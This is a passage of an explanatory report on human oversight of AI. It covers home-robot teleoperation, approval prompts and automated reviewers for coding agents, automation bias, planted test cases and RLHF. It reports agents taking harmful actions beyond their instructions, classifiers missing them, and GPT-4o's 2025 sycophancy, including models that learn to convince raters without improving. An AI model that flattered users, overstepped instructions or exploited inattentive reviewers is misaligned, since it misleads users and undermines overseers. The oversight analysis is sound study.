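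Sorting requests by what happens after a wrong answer would be better than giving the whole job one label. The agent is an adviser if the car can detect the mistake, but if the car relies on the answer to move past a hazard, the agent is making part of the driving decision and needs training and supervision to match.

### Operators inside the home

Remote workers often have much more control over home robots. In October 2025, 1X, a robotics company founded in Norway, opened orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot. It cost $20,000, or $499 a month, and 1X planned the first US deliveries for 2026. The company said NEO would do some chores by itself and owners could book a remote worker for chores it had not yet learned.

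During a booked session, the worker puts on a virtual reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves hand controllers. The robot's arms and hands follow while its software keeps it balanced. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried a NEO before orders opened, and a person controlled it during every chore she saw. The robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge ten feet away, and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. This was an early version, so later ones may be faster and do more by themselves.

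If a person controls the robot for the whole chore, its neglect time is zero and the fan-out is 0 + 1 = 1. The company then needs one worker for each robot in use, as if it had sent a cleaner to the house. Delay also matters, because a robot hand moving at half a metre per second travels ten centimetres during a 0.2-second delay, which is enough to knock over a glass.

The household has to let this worker see inside its home. 1X said that a worker could not take control without the owner's approval, that owners could mark areas off limits, and that the software could blur people in the worker's view. Lights on the robot's head would show when someone was controlling it.

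These protections are useful but leave gaps. Blurring people does not hide a bank statement on the table or medicine by the bed. The owner's approval also doesn't cover everyone in the home. A visitor or a cleaner may not know that the robot has a remote operator or what the lights mean, and a young child can't give meaningful consent. Robotaxi companies can avoid some of these problems. Motional, for example, gives its remote workers no access to the cameras or microphones inside the cabin. But a home robot's operator has to see the rooms to do the job.

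The company also wants recordings, because it can use an operator's movements to train the robot. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," 1X's chief executive Bernt Børnich told Stern. The household is consenting both to an operator seeing the kitchen during a chore and to the company possibly keeping a recording afterwards. Someone could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second, so it would be fairer to ask about them separately.

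Recordings from home robots can reach people the household never expected to see them. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2022 that test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner had taken intimate pictures in people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. Contract workers who labelled such images to train software had shared some of them in online groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the pictures came from special development robots whose users had agreed to send data for training. Keeping fewer recordings would reduce this risk, but it would also leave a robot's maker with less material for teaching it to work without an operator.

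## People who approve or reject an AI system's actions

Someone who reviews an AI agent's actions only has to approve or refuse what the agent proposes. This looks easier than the job of a remote operator, who often has to work out what a stuck machine should do. Unlike people who rate answers to help train a model, the reviewer decides whether an action happens.

Review is useful only if the reviewer rejects bad actions. These may be rare, so a reviewer who has stopped reading can look just like a careful one for weeks.

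### One approval request

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a hotel in Leeds. The agent finds a room and calls the hotel's booking tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that lets agents use outside tools. The room is non-refundable, and the tool's developer has programmed the tool to ask the customer before booking such rooms.

When a tool needs more input to finish a booking, its server sends a request for it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains how this step changed in the version of 28 July 2026. Previously, the server sent its question while it was still handling the agent's call. Now the server ends the call with a reply that contains the question and some text it will need to continue. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026) proposed the change in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, partly because a person may take days or months to answer,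 or never answer.

The client, the software that connects the agent to the server, then shows the customer a form. It has a message from the server, such as "Book two nights at £120 a night? You can't get a refund on this room." The fields below the message take text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a list. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the client to show which server sent the request and to let customers change their answers before sending them, such as by reducing the booking to one night.

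| Response | What the customer does | What the server should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Submits the form, with or without changes | Continue with these answers |
| Decline | Clicks "No" or "Reject" | Respect the refusal, and perhaps offer an alternative |
| Cancel | Closes the window without choosing | Perhaps ask again later |

If the customer accepts, the client calls the tool again with the answers and the saved text, and the server books the room or sends another question. If the customer declines, the agent might look for a hotel with free cancellation. It makes sense to treat closing the window differently from declining, because the customer may just have been busy.

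Much of this depends on how careful the tool's developer is. The developer writes the message and may leave out something the customer would want to know, such as a cleaning fee. The developer can also set default answers, which the client should fill in before showing the form. This saves typing but makes it easier to accept the form without reading it.

Servers may not use these forms to ask for passwords or payment details. They have to send the customer a link to a web page instead, and "accept" then means only that the customer agreed to open the page.

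In this example, the tool's developer decided which action needed approval. The client can also ask before the agent uses any tool. The Model Context Protocol guidance on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but developers don't have to follow it, so some products ask about nearly every step and others about very few. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file, but not before it read a file.

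### What a reviewer needs

An approval means little unless the reviewer has enough information, competence and time, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing.

The reviewer needs to know what the action will do. "Delete old files" isn't enough if they can't see which files. A summary from the agent may not help, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its summary. Zhu and Cai therefore want people to verify an agent's work with evidence other than the model's own account.

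Anthropic found some support for this when it built an automated reviewer for Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve a bad action. In tests, the reviewer did worse when it also saw the explanations and the results of earlier commands. A person may struggle to understand a command without an explanation, so it seems best to show people both, with the exact command first.

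People who approve an AI system's actions need enough relevant knowledge to understand what they see. The Stockholm baristas, for example, knew enough about cooking to reject their AI manager's plan for the eggs. Someone who can't read code can approve a command without being able to check it.

Deployers can easily overlook how much time review takes. A reviewer who gets 200 requests a day and spends two minutes on each needs six hours and 40 minutes. At 20 seconds each, the work takes a little over an hour, which is probably closer to what most deployers have in mind.

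A reviewer who can decline an AI system's actions has authority only if the refusals stand. If a manager overrides every refusal, the reviewer will soon stop refusing. Laws that require human oversight of some AI systems can ensure that there is a reviewer, but that person may still have a quota that discourages refusals.

Refusing an action is slightly inconvenient even for people who review their own agent's work. The agent stops or tries something else, and the user may have to explain what went wrong or do the task by hand. Approving takes one click and lets the work continue.

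### How often people approve

Most of the public data on approvals comes from Anthropic. The company studied the use of its own products, mainly by programmers, and it benefits if people conclude that its agents can work with less supervision.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic concludes that many users click through without reading. The company's article on building the automated reviewer gives an approval rate of 93 per cent, perhaps because it covers a different period.

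This conclusion may be right, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. If only one action in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of actions. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. Users do say no when they have an opinion, although many of these refusals probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger they had spotted.

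Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Most of these rules are very broad. About 62 per cent of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command or used a mode that skips the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

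Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops.

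Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder was more sceptical, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but experienced users still let about 91 per cent of turns run uninterrupted, and the data can't show whether they were watching.

The reasons for interrupting don't settle this either. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. Another 17 per cent of interruptions were because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. These users were paying some attention, but it takes much less attention to notice that a program has frozen than that it is about to delete the wrong data. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

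Anthropic also studied agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. Claude classified the tool calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high. Still, people seem to be less involved in complex tasks, where their help might matter most. This makes sense, because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical for users.

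### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Approval fatigue is a loss of attention after too many requests. Usage data can't measure either well, because nobody knows which approved actions a careful person would have refused. Researchers do know this in an experiment, because they choose the bad actions themselves.

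Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Approving the command would not have run it, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen.

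Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but careless testers may also have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, because approving everything without reading is faster. Putting the dangerous command at a random position would have helped to rule this out, but Anthropic does not say whether it did so.

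The experiment shows that a permission prompt can fail badly even when the danger is visible. The exact rate is harder to apply to ordinary work. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Some may have approved the command because they lacked the competence to recognise it as dangerous, rather than because of automation bias. Anthropic also published the result in its announcement of the feature that replaces the prompts.

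Automation bias also affects people with years of training. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Half of them, chosen at random, received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. This half scored about 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. Part of the gap comes from losing useful help, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none.

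Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI system's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated only 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced 46 per cent. Hiring experts as reviewers would therefore reduce errors but still leave many.

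### When a person improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI. It is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 earlier experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the business school at the researchers' university. In each experiment, researchers had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

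On average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Martech Zone, a marketing site, wrongly reports that they did worse than either one alone. People with AI generally did better than people without it, but the AI would often have done better still on its own.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake reviews in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who knew more about birds than the AI could probably tell when to ignore it, whereas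 people who couldn't recognise a fake review had no good way to tell when the AI was wrong.

Combinations of people and AI tended to fall short on decisions but showed promise on creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024). The finding on creative work is less secure because only about a tenth of the results involved creating something.

Because an approval is a decision, these results give reason to doubt that adding a reviewer always makes an AI agent safer. If the software is better at judging whether a command is dangerous, a reviewer with the final say may reduce safety by allowing commands the software would have blocked. But the reviewer may know more than the software about other questions. A booking program can check the price of a hotel, for example, but only the customer knows how likely the trip is to be cancelled. Deployers should ask reviewers the questions that reviewers are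 better placed to answer.

The meta-analysis covers experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of today's agents existed. In many of these experiments, people received one recommendation at a time and made the decision themselves. Reviewing an AI agent's actions is usually harder, because the reviewer may have to keep track of what the agent has already done.

### Review when there is too much to read

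He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company that announced in June 2025 that it wanted to double its engineers' output with AI. They measured output in pull requests, which are changes that a developer proposes to a program and a colleague normally reviews before they are added. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, about 90 per cent of the pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

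The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

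Reviews with comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent of the total, but the total became 3.1 times as large, so there were about 1.7 times as many of them. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each wrote slightly more reviews with comments on average, and they did not simply become lazier. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Each person seems to have had a limited capacity for careful review, and when more work came in, the rest got a quick approval or no human review.

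A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. The company's quality figures also give no sign of a sudden collapse in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and those who submitted AI-written changes did not go on to fix bugs unusually often. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years.

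The company's target may also have affected reviewers. It counted merged pull requests, so a reviewer who refused one lowered a colleague's score. The researchers do not report that anyone suffered for refusing, but the target rewarded approvals whether or not they were deserved.

### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose a reviewer receives 200 requests a day and one in 100 is harmful. The number of harmful actions that get through each day is

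missed = N × h × (1 − c)

Here N is the number of requests a day, h is the share that are harmful and c is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer catches. With N = 200 and h = 0.01, there are two harmful requests a day. A careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent lets through 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 a day. A tired reviewer who catches 20 per cent lets through 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 a day. Over 250 working days, the careful reviewer lets through 100 harmful actions and the tired reviewer lets through 400.

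A manager would have great difficulty telling the careful reviewer from the tired one by their approval rates. If neither refuses anything harmless, the careful reviewer approves 99.2 per cent of requests and the tired one 99.8 per cent. The difference is about one refusal a day, and it could easily be hidden if the tired reviewer refuses a harmless request now and then.

Rarity also makes the harmful requests harder to notice. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search for certain objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. People who rarely find what they are looking for may stop expecting to find it, whether they are searching images or reading commands, though the two tasks differ.

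The formula gives every harmful action the same weight. A deployer would do better to give a deleted database far more weight than a misnamed file, and to have the reviewer spend most of their time on the actions that could do the most damage.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

One remedy is to send the reviewer fewer requests. Suppose a software filter forwards only 20 of the 200 requests, including 90 per cent of the harmful ones. On average, the filter lets 0.2 harmful actions a day through without review and sends the other 1.8 to the reviewer.

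If the lighter load lets a tired reviewer catch 80 per cent, the total missed is 0.2 + 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 a day, about a third of the earlier 1.6. If the reviewer still catches only 20 per cent, the total is 0.2 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.64, slightly worse than having no filter. With these numbers, the filter helps only if the reviewer uses the saved time to check more carefully and catches more than about 22 per cent.

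Claude Code's auto mode removes most requests for the user's approval. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. An AI model called a classifier examines riskier actions, and if it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August 2026.

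The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. It also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions. If these rates held for the invented reviewer's 200 requests, the classifier would miss 0.34 harmful actions a day and block 0.8 harmless ones. This is slightly better than the careful reviewer and far better than the tired one.

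Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The experiment is better evidence because the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

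Anthropic admits that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. The classifier's mistakes suggest which cases to send to the user. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Asking the user whether they had agreed would probably have prevented many of these errors.

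A deployer could also ask the reviewer only about actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic classified 0.8 per cent of the actions in its sample of other companies' agents as irreversible. If the same share applied to the 200 daily requests, the reviewer would have one or two a day and could spend half an hour on each. But those actions are hard to recognise reliably beforehand, since a message that looks routine may contain a customer's private data.

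The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works, whatever its abilities. A deployer can therefore require approval for every payment, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes with money, and let it correct spelling without asking.

### Planted test cases

Because a deployer can learn so little from approval rates, it can add harmless test requests that look harmful and count how many the reviewer refuses. Anthropic's experiment used this method. The method is safe as long as approving a test request does nothing. Reviewers should know that such tests take place, even if they don't know when.

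Two planted requests a day would give 50 results in 25 working days. If the reviewer caught 80 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. That margin is too wide to rank two good reviewers but easily narrow enough to tell one who catches 80 per cent from one who catches 20 per cent.

Planted cases may also keep people alert. Airport X-ray machines already sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of a passenger's bag and then notify the screener that it was a test. In a follow-up study in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers were better at finding rare targets after short bursts of searching with many targets and feedback on each answer. Part of the improvement came from a greater willingness to report a target, which also leads to more false alarms.

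A deployer would have to add 20 planted requests to the daily 200 to raise the share of harmful-looking requests from one in 100 to one in ten. This would give reviewers 10 per cent more work when they may already have too much. Nobody has yet shown that adding so many planted requests improves the review of AI agents over months, so the case for planting a few to measure attention is stronger than the case for planting many to increase it.

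### Second reviewers

If two careful reviewers each miss 20 per cent of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, both miss 4 per cent, and the number that gets through falls from 0.4 to 0.08 a day. Two tired reviewers who each miss 80 per cent still both miss 64 per cent, or 1.28 a day, so adding the second tired reviewer doubles the cost and removes only a fifth of the errors.

But reviewers who see the same unclear information are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Anthropic's experiment allows a rough check. The classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of these, or about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of those the classifier blocked. Blocking every command that either refused would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. Adding distracted testers to the classifier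 would therefore have helped very little, though careful ones might have caught much more.

Reviewers of different kinds may complement each other better than reviewers of the same kind. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examines reviews of scientific papers with the help of 45 expert scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two people and 5.1 per cent for a person and an AI. Three copies of one checking program may therefore provide much less than three times the protection of a single copy. The exact percentages won't carry over to people who approve commands, because they give a single answer, while scientific reviewers write long lists of criticisms.

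Automated review can also replace human review without anyone planning it. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review began as an addition and soon covered more pull requests than human review did. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and track which code people no longer read.

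## Human preferences and feelings as input

People who rate a model's answers during training shape what it later writes for all its users, whereas a reviewer approves single actions. People also supply feeling directly, for example when a worker writes affectionate messages to a lonely customer under an invented name.

### How choices become a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to increase its reward. In a game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody can write a similar rule for scoring how helpful or considerate an answer is, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates the reward from people's choices. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons of short video clips.

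Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their cover letter is ready to send. The model writes two answers. Answer A praises the opening but points out that the letter names the wrong company, and answer B says the letter is excellent. A rater reads both and chooses one. Raters repeat this for thousands of requests.

The developer then fits a second model, called a reward model, to these choices. It reads an answer and returns a score, r. The usual formula links two scores to the chance that a rater prefers answer A:

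P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent, and with a lead of 2 points it is about 88 per cent. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the chance. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made.

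In the last step, the chatbot's model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read these answers, so a small group of raters can influence many conversations. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and compare the model's outputs. Pairs of contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73 per cent of the time.

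The scores reflect how often people choose an answer, but not how strongly they prefer it. If every rater slightly prefers A, the formula requires a very large gap between the scores. If half the raters love A and the other half find it insulting, the gap is zero.

### When people like the worse answer

Raters can prefer an answer for reasons unrelated to its quality. The applicant with the cover letter may enjoy answer B more, even if it doesn't help them get the job.

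Training can turn a mild preference for flattery into a strong habit. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose the flattering answer over the critical one. The formula then gives the flattering answer a lead of about 0.405. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. With the common form of this penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by

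exp(score lead / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold. A model that originally flattered the applicant one time in ten would now do so more than 85 per cent of the time, although four raters in ten preferred the criticism. Real training approximates this idealised result, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

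Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as making answers look better to the people who judge them instead of improving the answers.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited the flattery. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change, so we can't tell how much the buttons contributed.

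Such clicks still deserve more caution than paid comparisons. A user who clicks thumbs-up usually sees only one answer and can't compare it with a franker one. The user is also the person being flattered, whereas a hired rater judges answers given to somebody else. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

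OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem partly because they also relied on users' approval, which is a poor way to detect flattery if users enjoy it. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well.

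Earlier research had shown that this could happen. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to difficult reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing these people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

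Later in 2025, after the GPT-4o episode, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the model again, even though the replies made them less willing to repair a quarrel. A company that judges its models by ratings and return visits could therefore mistake flattery for an improvement.

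Developers can reduce the problem by asking raters to check facts before they choose, or by asking users again later, when they know how the advice turned out. The applicant could judge the two answers better after the employer had replied. But delayed ratings are more expensive to collect, and many users would never respond.

### Pulses and faces as rewards

People can provide a reward without choosing or clicking. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used drivers' pulses to train a simulated car. Under stress, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, so the pulse wave in a fingertip shrinks. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

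Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. McDuff and Kapoor then trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the view through the windscreen. The car that learned to drive never received anybody's live pulse. At each moment, it received a mixture of two numbers:

total reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

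The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, and λ set its weight. Suppose the task and pulse rewards both run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.25. Speeding close to a wall might earn 0.8 for the task but only 0.2 for the pulse, for a total of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. Driving more slowly in the open might earn 0.5 and 0.9, for a total of 0.80, so the car would learn to drive that way instead.

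Cars trained on a suitable mixture of the task and the pulse learned faster than cars trained on the task alone, and drove for longer before they collided. Cars trained with too much weight on the pulse stayed safe by hardly moving. The pulse probably helped because the predicted stress rises as the car approaches the wall, whereas an ordinary crash penalty arrives only after the crash.

A distance sensor could also provide an early warning, so McDuff and Kapoor tested a reward based on the exact distance to the wall. The pulse-based reward worked better, perhaps because drivers also tense up at other things, such as fast turns. But the main results used predictions from only one driver's data, which were the least accurate of the four sets, though the researchers say the other drivers' data gave similar results. The experiment also took place entirely in a simulator, so it doesn't show how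 the method would work on a road.

Faces are harder to interpret than pulses. A smile can express pleasure or frustration, and it may come before or after the event that caused it. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to make an AI system learn from the faces of people who had not been asked to teach it. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care how it did.

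The researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. Six of them watched the recordings with the game's objects disguised and guessed which objects were good and which were bad. Five did better than chance on average, but the result was statistically significant for only one. The faces therefore contained useful information, though most people struggled to extract it.

A neural network then learned to estimate the reward from facial movements, nods and head shakes. It received no information about the game, so the researchers could try it on other tasks. In live sessions with ten new viewers, the taxi used these estimates to work out which objects to seek and which to avoid. In nine of the ten sessions, it scored better than a taxi moving at random. In seven, it ended up favouring a set of rewards that led to the best behaviour.

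Cui and colleagues also applied a modified version to recordings of people watching a robot sort rubbish. The network ranked the robot's eight performances fairly well, with a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. These results are promising for such a small set of recordings, but random movement is an easy standard to beat. The viewers also sat alone in a room with nothing else to look at, whereas someone at home might frown at a text message while the robot was doing its job perfectly.

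Researchers have since tried to use such reactions for more limited purposes. In 2022, Maia Stiber and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University trained a system to detect a robot's mistakes as they happened from people's facial responses. In 2023, Kate Candon and colleagues at Yale reported that players' nonverbal reactions could help predict how they wanted an automated partner in a video game to behave. Detecting that something has gone wrong may be a more realistic goal for a robot than learning a whole task from faces. Companies that train language models still rely mainly on written examples, comparisons and clicks, along with ratings from other AI models.

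These signals take no effort to give, which is part of their appeal, but consent matters more because most people can't stop their pulse from changing the way a rater can decline to click. Cui and colleagues warn that a company could secretly record reactions to political messages or advertisements and use them to make the messages more persuasive. Their own participants agreed to the recording but learned only that it was for research, because knowing its purpose might have changed how they reacted. Withholding the purpose is defensible in a short experiment with an explanation afterwards, but it would be much harder to defend in a product that monitors someone every day.

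### The same reply under different labels

How much a reply comforts someone depends partly on who they think wrote it. Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested this in nine studies with 6,282 people, reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*. An AI model wrote all the replies, but the researchers attributed some of them to a human. People rated the replies attributed to a human as more empathic and supportive than those attributed to an AI, and felt better after reading them.

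In the first study, 725 participants each described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and received a reply. Labelling the reply "human" rather than "AI" raised its empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated this study with a newer model and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. This suggests that the original result wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't show that the effect has grown, because the margin of error for such a small group runs from about 0.23 to 0.71.

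Other researchers have found that people rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four studies in which 556 people compared replies to descriptions of good and bad experiences. In the third study, the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis line. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between a human and an AI before receiving a reply, and always told them truthfully who had written it.

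| Experiment | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, study 3, no labels | 126 | Crisis responders | 0.83 on a 5-point scale |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, study 3, true labels | 121 | Crisis responders | 0.38 on a 5-point scale |
| Wenger and colleagues, study 2, true labels | 196 | Student research assistants | 0.83 on a 7-point scale |
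| Wenger and colleagues, study 3, true labels | 195 | Writers selected for high quality | 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Wenger and colleagues, study 4, true labels | 148 | Online participants | 0.26 on a 7-point scale |

The figures for Wenger and colleagues are for how empathic the replies seemed, and those for Ovsyannikova and colleagues are for compassion.

These findings are compatible because the wording and the label have separate effects. In the study with crisis responders, the AI's replies led by 0.83 when readers didn't know who wrote them and by 0.38 when the replies were truthfully labelled, so the advantage of a human label was about 0.45. Rubin and colleagues measured only the label's effect, because an AI had written every reply.

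The AI's lead should therefore shrink when people write better replies. This fits the results from Wenger and colleagues, whose selected writers came much closer to the AI than the student assistants did, but the two studies also used different situations. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which correctly labelled human and AI replies made people feel equally heard, so the two effects seem to have cancelled out there.

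The crisis responders may also do better in their usual work than they did in the experiment. They normally talk to callers on the telephone, where they can ask questions, respond to a trembling voice and wait in silence. The experiment tested them only on a single written reply, a task that language models do particularly well. The people who rated the replies were also bystanders, who may look for different things in a reply than someone in distress would.

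Wenger and colleagues found that people still tended to choose a human, in 57 to 62 per cent of cases across the four studies. This preference is modest, and in two of the studies about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. People rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have sent different kinds of problems to the AI. But the fourth study used participants' own experiences, which makes it more convincing than the studies that used imaginary ones.

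People may prefer a human reply because the person who wrote it has spent time on somebody else's troubles. Participants did value effort, but they thought the AI had put more effort into its replies. They may have judged effort from the text, since a detailed reply looks like hard work even if a computer produced it in seconds. The preference may also reflect a general reluctance to take personal advice from machines, rather than anything special about empathy.

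The kind of empathy seems to matter too. Rubin and colleagues found that the label made the most difference for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. In Zhao's version, the difference was smaller for understanding, and too small to be statistically convincing. This makes sense because readers can tell from the words alone whether a reply has understood the problem, but "I feel for you" is a claim about the writer, which they have good reason to doubt if they think the writer is a program.

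Not everyone reacts this way. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* quotes one participant who found the chatbot's imitation of empathy annoying, and another who said a message felt kind even though they knew it was automated.

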